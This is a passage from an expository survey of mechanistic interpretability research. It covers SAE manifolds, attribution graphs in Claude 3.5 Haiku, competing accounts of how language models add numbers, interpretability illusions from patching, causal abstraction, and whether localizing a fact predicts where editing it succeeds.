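Bhalla and colleagues also tried to work out which latents belong together without using the known answer. They recorded only whether each latent was active (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

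*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The number *h* reflects how often a latent is active overall. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling *J* between two latents is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Capture produces mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. The seven weekday latents would have strong negative couplings, because a "Monday" latent and a "Tuesday" latent are never active on the same word, whereas unrelated latents sometimes are. Grouping latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, largely recovered the known manifolds.

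Five types of SAE were trained on Llama 3.1 8B. For manifolds that had already been identified, adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the manifold needed, as expected from dilution. Some of the latents for calendar years responded to a particular last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

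Couplings also separated latents for colours, days and temperature better than the similarity of their directions did. This is a problem for Engels and colleagues' grouping method, but the comparison involved only three latents per concept. When applied to a whole dictionary, the coupling method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues do not report an intervention on the new group, so its label is still a hypothesis.

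### Does curvature explain the failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues claim that this geometry explains three known problems with SAEs: unstable dictionaries, unreliable steering and misleading labels. In their experiments, SAEs spread the manifolds over many latents. This could plausibly cause all three problems, but the team only partly tested whether it does.

Curved concepts could explain the instability of SAEs, because many dictionaries describe a curve equally well. Turning the four axes of the weekday example by 20 degrees gives four new latents that also rebuild every day exactly. Bhalla and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. When they compared different types of SAE, individual directions matched poorly, but the latent values on a given manifold had much the same structure. They did not show that curves caused the differences between random seeds that other researchers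 reported. Curvature also can't be the only problem, since most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained failed even on artificial features that were all straight directions.

The argument about steering is that adding a single latent pushes the activation off the manifold. For example, adding the "Monday" direction, (1, 0), to Thursday, (−0.90, 0.43), gives (0.10, 0.43), which is well inside the circle and points between Tuesday and Wednesday. The experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues support the general idea, since steering along straight paths produced unnatural outputs. But those paths ran between averages of real activations, not along SAE latents, and neither group tested whether following a manifold fixes the failures that others found when steering with single latents.

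The plots for years show that one latent can respond to only a small part of a variable. None of these studies measured how often this makes automatic labels wrong. A label that describes only that part may still be correct. Labels such as "Tuesday" and "years ending in 7" can pass the test for selectivity, but they leave out how the latent relates to its neighbours.

### A variable with values

These representations are better described as encoding a variable, as in "this plane represents the day of the week, and the angle indicates which day". Unlike a list of seven concepts, this description implies that the values have an order and exclude one another. It should also specify the possible values. Based on the evidence from Gupta and colleagues, the weekday variable has seven values, and "Tuesday evening" is not a point between two of them.

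If a concept is a curve or a surface, the tests apply to the whole variable. To test whether the network uses the variable, a researcher has to replace one value with another and check that the output changes to match, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. To test reproducibility, she should compare the shapes that two dictionaries describe, since their individual latents may differ.

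Selectivity is harder to establish than the neat circles suggest. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that representations of the same weekday were spread over a radius 0.65 times that of the circle, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the circle's radius apart. The surrounding text shifted all seven days together, so a fixed region labelled "Tuesday" would also contain other days from other contexts. After they subtracted this shift, the spread fell to 0.23 and the seven days separated clearly. But to calculate the shift, they had to run each passage seven times, once with each weekday.

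They could make that correction because they knew the seven values in advance. Gurnee and colleagues point out that describing a manifold directly is straightforward for known quantities but much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise. A researcher can average the activations for each line length from 1 to 150, but nobody has a comparable list of values for a concept such as deception.

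## What do circuits show about how a network uses a concept?

Ablating a "Texas" latent can show that a network uses it, but not what the latent contributes or which later parts of the network it affects. To find out, researchers trace a circuit, meaning the features or neurons whose connections produce a behaviour. If the circuit shows that "Dallas" activates the latent and the latent then helps produce "Austin", this supports the label "Texas", adding to the evidence from the texts on which the latent is most active.

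### Building an attribution graph

The effect of one SAE latent on another is hard to trace. Each latent usually combines very many neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the effect depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this problem by replacing the neurons with a transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to produce attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one word on one prompt.

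The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the neurons in that layer and every later layer. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. The transcoder doesn't replace the attention layers, which move information between tokens, so the researchers record the attention pattern on the prompt and hold it fixed.

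They then calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one:

contribution of *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the value of the earlier latent, and *w*ₛₜ measures how closely what it writes matches what the later latent reads. Suppose a "Dallas" latent writes (1, 0, 2) and a "Texas" latent reads with the weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.2). Then *w*ₛₜ is 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the "Dallas" latent has a value of 4, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the "Texas" latent. If everything else contributes 1.0, "Dallas" accounts for two-thirds of the total. In a real graph, *w*ₛₜ also includes the paths that run through attention from one token to another.

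The transcoder imitates the model imperfectly, so the researchers add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an error term, a fixed list of numbers for that prompt. The error terms guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, so this match isn't evidence that the substitute reaches the output in the same way. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token in only about half of the test prompts.

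Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and scale those going into each latent so that they add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along every path and add up the paths:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*A* contains the shares for direct connections, *A*² those for two-step paths, and so on. If "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of "Texas" and "Texas" supplies half of "say Austin", the path through all three has a strength of one-third. The default settings remove about 90% of the latents and other nodes, and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.

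Next, the researchers group related latents, because single latents are often too narrow. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes twelve of the prompts with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve, so the label "say 'during'" could apply only to a group. The researchers group the latents by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of latents in that model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their values, and check whether other groups and the output change as predicted. Some effects on other latents match the graph automatically, because the procedure holds earlier layers at the altered values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

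### What the graph leaves out

Error terms have no inputs, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that error terms often account for a considerable share, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt with scrambled spelling that asked for malware. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

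Graphs hold attention fixed, which hides another part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent that is active after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. That choice depended on where the model attended, which the graph takes as given. Graphs also omit inactive latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being suppressed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress.

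The transcoder may also compute the right output through different steps from the network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit of several steps. The transcoder rewrote this circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, which the usual sparsity penalties encouraged. Because such a rewrite removes steps, it gives more reason to distrust a graph that shows a direct connection than one that shows an intermediate step.

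Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by comparing the predicted influence of one latent on another with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. They found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later, so the graphs are more reliable for a latent's nearby effects than for long chains of effects.

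### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first finding the state and then its capital, or by recalling a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and the word "capital" activates latents that promote the names of capitals. The Texas latents and the capital latents together activate latents that promote "Austin".

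When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active, but the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. So Texas and the request for a capital contribute separately to the answer.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate concept, Texas, with California. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the latents for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents, the model answered "Sacramento".

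This result is hard to explain if "Texas" is only a by-product of reading "Dallas", because the prompt still said "Dallas" when the answer changed to California's capital. The "California" latents may instead promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Making the same swap in a prompt about the state's largest city would test this, since the answer should become "Los Angeles" if the alternative is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted places that were not US states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

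The swap shows that the two-step route through the state can determine the answer when researchers intervene on it, but not how much that route contributed to the original answer. The shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin" by itself. The same problem arises with Inspector Clouseau, who could have relied on either the hotel or the train. The shortcut is also more likely than the two-step route to be an artefact, since the transcoder may have merged some steps.

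The concept is attributed to a group of latents that the researchers assembled for this prompt. The group passes the test for use, and the answer "Sacramento" is the kind of induced mistake sought in the test for misrepresentation. Nobody has shown that a second transcoder would yield the same group, or that the group is active whenever Texas is relevant and only then.

### Planning a rhyme

The same method showed a model using a concept before writing the word for it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed words in the middle of the second line as well as the rhyme, so the model had used the planned word to choose the words before it.

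Lindsey and colleagues then inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention worked only at the line break. The label "rabbit" is therefore correct but incomplete, because the latents at the line break specify a word for the end of the next line. This is a small example of Chalmers's distinction between finding a concept and finding out how a system uses it.

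Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder sometimes lacks latents for the planned words. They estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They say that even in those cases they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work.

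### Three accounts of adding two numbers

Addition is a good test of circuit methods because researchers can run every problem of a given size and know all the answers. It also remains to be explained in the months-of-the-year example, where Llama 3.1 8B converts the question into an ordinary sum. Three groups have explained how language models add, and their explanations seem incompatible.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, start from how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie on what they call a generalised helix, which combines a line with four circles. A number *a* has one coordinate that grows with *a*, and two more for each circle:

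cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with *T* = 10, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same point as 180 degrees, or five-tenths of a turn, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, the same procedure gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with *T* = 10.

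Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. In a prompt with a different first number, they replaced that number's activation with the point on the helix for the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the whole original activation and 6.1 for nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. At the end of the prompt, the activation followed a helix for the sum.

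Kantamneni and Tegmark then worked out which parts of GPT-J are involved. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. There is good evidence for the helices before and after this step, but the proposed rotation between them is still a hypothesis.

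Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the result: a latent for "about 36 plus about 60" activates another for "a sum near 92". The other works out the last digit: a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "a sum ending in 5". The two routes combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

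They call the latents that combine two digits "lookup table" latents, and a short argument shows why something like them is necessary. A latent adds up what it receives from each number, say *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose one latent detects sums of 5, so that it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The totals for these two problems add up to

*u*(1) + *v*(4) + *u*(2) + *v*(3)

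Suppose a latent reads two numbers directly, adds a weighted contribution from each, and activates when the total is high enough. To detect a sum of 5, it must activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the latent's totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also activate for at least one of the latter, although neither sum is 5. The latent therefore can't detect the sum directly from the two numbers, and the network needs an intermediate step.

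Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup latent for 6 and 9 was active on texts that contain no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This partly answers Yetman's worry that a representation found on one task might be useless on any other.

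The third account describes the least orderly mechanism. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all four basic arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one such rule.

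Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many weak rules that each make the right answer a little more likely, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

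| Account | Last digit of the sum | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circle with *T* = 10 | Line, and circle with *T* = 100 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Lookup latents, then "ends in 5" | Latents such as "near 92" |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for results with a given remainder | Neurons for results in a given range |

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10) − 0.9 for a sum *s* and replaces negative results with zero. If *s* ends in 5, the neuron outputs 0.1. For any other last digit, the cosine is at most 0.81, so the neuron outputs zero. We can correctly describe this neuron either as detecting one point on a circle or as following the rule "the sum ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark found that combinations of such cosine waves described the important neurons in GPT-J well enough to preserve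 about 75% of their performance.

The accounts do conflict on whether there is one general procedure. A rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of rules may cover some pairs better than others. Removing neurons by rule doesn't settle this, because removing the neurons for "ends in 5" would mainly damage sums that end in 5 even if each neuron read one part of a circle. To settle it, someone would have to show how the two helices become one. The lookup latents are a plausible candidate for that step, but they come from a different model, and nobody has connected them to the helix.

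Neither the helix nor the "bag of heuristics" is a complete picture. Ameisen and colleagues found latents for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which the helix's four circles can't describe. The helix also did worse than principal component analysis on three of the five other tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, such as multiplying by 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the heuristics feed into one another in a definite order, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics".

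For attributing concepts, the agreement is more useful than the dispute. Three methods that use different units all find separate representations of a sum's last digit and its approximate size. The concept "the last digit of the sum" therefore passes a demanding test of reproducibility, which the claim "the model adds by rotating a helix" has not yet passed. In all these models, numbers of this size are single tokens, so a model that processes one digit at a time may add differently.

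### Circuits without a dictionary

Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits from neurons, without a transcoder, and so did Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce, in their study of verb agreement. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network itself, so a full set of them leaves no reconstruction error, and they don't change when someone trains a new dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders on the 18-layer model. They report that graphs built from neurons can still be useful, but that transcoders did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and ease of interpretation. They set weak neuron activations to zero and used language models to score ease of interpretation. Better descriptions of neurons could narrow the gap in interpretation if Cammarata's audit is right about how many neurons have one main function, but they wouldn't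 reduce the number of neurons a researcher has to follow.

Another option is to train the network differently. Weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues class among the methods that make a network interpretable by design, leaves most of the weights at zero. OpenAI has trained transformers this way. Each neuron in GPT-J has 4,096 incoming weights, and a researcher who wants to know what drives the neuron has to consider all of them. If only a few were nonzero, the researcher could read the circuit from the weights, without a transcoder to stand in for the neurons. But that circuit would explain only the sparse network. An ordinary model may do the same task in another way, as the three accounts of addition suggest.

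### What a latent responds to and what it does

Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they labelled the addition latents from ordinary text. They thought the lookup latent for 6 and 9 was a latent for sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next. Both descriptions fit the same texts, but they place the latent at different points in the circuit.

A latent's effect can also depend on the context. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a simple sum. Other latents represent that there is more to calculate, and the network then uses the 9 to calculate 27.

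*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such variation is. It calls a latent "value-like" if it carries the same information in every context, as a latent for Paris would, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

The study used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. It removed the same latent in many contexts and measured how the model's scores for all possible next words changed. The baseline was the model's scores when it ran on the SAE's full reconstruction rather than the original activation, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of the latent.

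If a latent always did the same thing, these changes would all point in one direction, but few latents behaved this way. The effects of value-like latents, which the researchers selected with questions about which country a city is in, more often stayed within a few directions. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, as one would expect from copying. If the word to copy is "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in another, removing the same latent lowers the score of a different word each time.

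Some of the difference in effects between the two groups may come from how the researchers selected them. They chose the value-like latents by their effect in an intervention and the pointer-like ones by when they were active. The first group was also far larger, with 12,900 members in one of the SAEs, compared with 5 pointer-like latents for the copying task. The finding that few latents of either kind have one consistent effect doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

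A pointer-like latent can pass the test for use without representing a concept. "Copies the word that came next last time" describes such a latent better than any list of the words it has copied. The latent is also a poor tool for steering, because adding its direction can't specify which word to copy. A preliminary post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) proposes using a latent's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with it will change behaviour.

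### Giving up on a complete account

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and that he learned little in the first half of that year, when the aim was to improve scores such as reconstruction quality.

Researchers can make many attributions without completely decomposing the network's computation. The Texas swap changed the model's answer even though the graph left much of the computation unexplained. Claiming that a concept is absent requires a more complete account. To say that no part of a model represented deception while it wrote an answer, a researcher would have to know what the error terms contain and why the model attended to the tokens it did.

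## Can a false attribution pass an intervention test?

A wrong label can pass an intervention test, because an intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and because researchers often find their interventions by searching for ones that work. Still, correctly predicting an intervention's effect is the strongest common evidence that a network uses a concept. For example, when researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected from the labels.

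### Waking a dormant neuron

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 in sentences about dogs and −1 in sentences about pianos, but its outgoing weights are all zero, so it affects nothing. The second is 0 in every sentence, although a higher value would make the network more likely to write "bark". The layer's activation is therefore (1, 0) for dogs and (−1, 0) for pianos. The network handles dogs without using this layer.

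A researcher patches from a dog sentence into a piano sentence along the direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71). This replaces the value along *v* and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

patched = piano + (*v*·dog − *v*·piano)*v*

The values along *v* are 0.71 for the dog sentence and −0.71 for the piano sentence, a difference of 1.41. Adding 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the piano sentence's activation gives a patched activation of (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, and the network outputs that the piano barks.

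| What the researcher copies from the dog sentence | Patched piano activation | Effect on "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | None |
| Value along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | More likely |

The direction correlates with dogs because of the first neuron and affects the output because of the second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and describe the two parts of the direction as "causally disconnected" and "dormant", respectively.

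They found a case in the language model GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to pick the other name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing. The layer turns 3,072 neuron values into only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected directions, along which a change has no effect on the output.

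Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradually adjusting it until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched once among the neurons of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the average preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

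| What the researchers replaced | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Among the neurons, the patch lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. So the same search method found one direction that the model appears to use and one that it doesn't. The test sentences contained new names and wordings, so memorised examples don't explain the result.

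### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as ordinary in distributed representations. Their main argument uses the original paper's toy network, which copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

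Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) also gives an output of 5, but it does so by changing the activation to (3, 2, 1), which turns on the dormant second unit. Wu and colleagues then apply the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of only 1.8, so by that standard the right direction is an illusion too.

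This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

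The reply is more convincing about measurement. Patching the neurons of layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues treat the 4.2% as a null result. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

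Wu and colleagues' search gave similar figures, about 4% for the neurons and 70% for the residual stream. Both groups therefore doubt that the neurons of layer 8 carry the order of the names. The layer could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which the patch separated. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, when the effect couldn't come from anything the layer had learned.

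### Matching an untrained network to an algorithm

Patching along a direction is a special case of the test used in causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm here is a series of steps with named intermediate values. For example, one algorithm for the sentence about Mary and John first works out whether the names follow the pattern ABBA or ABAB, and then picks the answer. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, a researcher matches "pattern" to some part of the activation, swaps that part between two sentences, and checks whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

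The matching requires a reversible map that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the pattern. If the map is linear, these coordinates are directions. The definition also allows nonlinear maps, which might seem attractive if networks store some concepts in complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

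- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A false attribution can pass mainly because of the second and third conditions. If every sentence has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can use the activation to identify the sentence, calculate the pattern itself, and after the swap choose an activation that leads to the right name. The network then has to supply only a distinct activation for each sentence and a way to produce each name.

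Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm for the two names perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were still random. After training, it still matched the two smallest models, which never learn the task, but less accurately. So the fifth condition wasn't necessary in practice.

Nonlinear maps also removed evidence about where the network held intermediate values. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, a linear map was much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where those values were. A nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate in every layer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the required map. For an algorithm that began by copying the first input, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type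 of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

Two restrictions give the claim some content again. One is to allow only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most powerful nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. A linear map can still describe weekdays arranged in a circle. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and even these sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

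The other restriction is to test the map on different material. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. New sentences alone are not enough, since the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Hewitt and Liang used random tags to show the same weakness in large probes. Testing on different material is the better safeguard because it doesn't assume anything about how networks store concepts.

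### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Even with a limited choice of maps, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

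There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is "A or B, but not both", with the intermediate values "A or B" and "A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". Both versions always give the same final answer, but when both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first version and both 0 in the second. The two versions are therefore different hypotheses about what happens inside the network.

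Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Next, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

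These numbers overstate how many distinct explanations there are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. Even so, two different algorithms passed the same causal test in one network, and that result holds however circuits are counted.

Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because this left it with less spare capacity. Language models might therefore have fewer possible interpretations, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

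Selecting the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for excluding each part, or testing an explanation by several criteria. They also consider dropping the requirement that the explanation be unique. That would be reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but it would not be enough to support the claim that a particular neuron represents "A and B".

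Researchers can't list all the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody knows how many other groups of latents would have passed the Texas test. The swap still shows that changing that group affects the answer.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Model editing seems to offer a practical check on where a network stores a fact. If a certain layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location, editing that layer should be the best way to make the model say the tower is in Rome. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J got right.

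Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then edited the facts at nine layers with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had used to edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

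At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Which layer was edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. This makes the low correlation less surprising, but it also means that an edit's success at one layer is poor evidence of what that layer stored, since edits worked at almost every layer. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. In the one most like tracing, success did depend on the tracing results, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

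The subspace illusion is one explanation. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL have nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction nearly eliminated the effect. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This is an objection to using the edit as evidence of where the fact was stored, but not to using it to change the model, which is its purpose.

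Tracing measures where an activation carries enough information to restore an answer, while an edit shows where new weights can override an answer. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong.

### Matching the claim to the experiment

In each of these cases, the intervention had the effect that the researchers reported, and the mistake would lie in claiming more than that. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causality (not the 2025 paper on consistent dictionaries), sorts claims by the evidence they need. It uses a ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

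- An associational claim is that an activation predicts whether the model refuses. A probe can support this.
- An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. Patching, ablation and steering can support this.
- A counterfactual claim is that, on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

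Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish another kind. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Their result depends on how they classified verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

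The distinction between interventional and counterfactual claims is less of a problem for networks than for people. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed, as with Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs.

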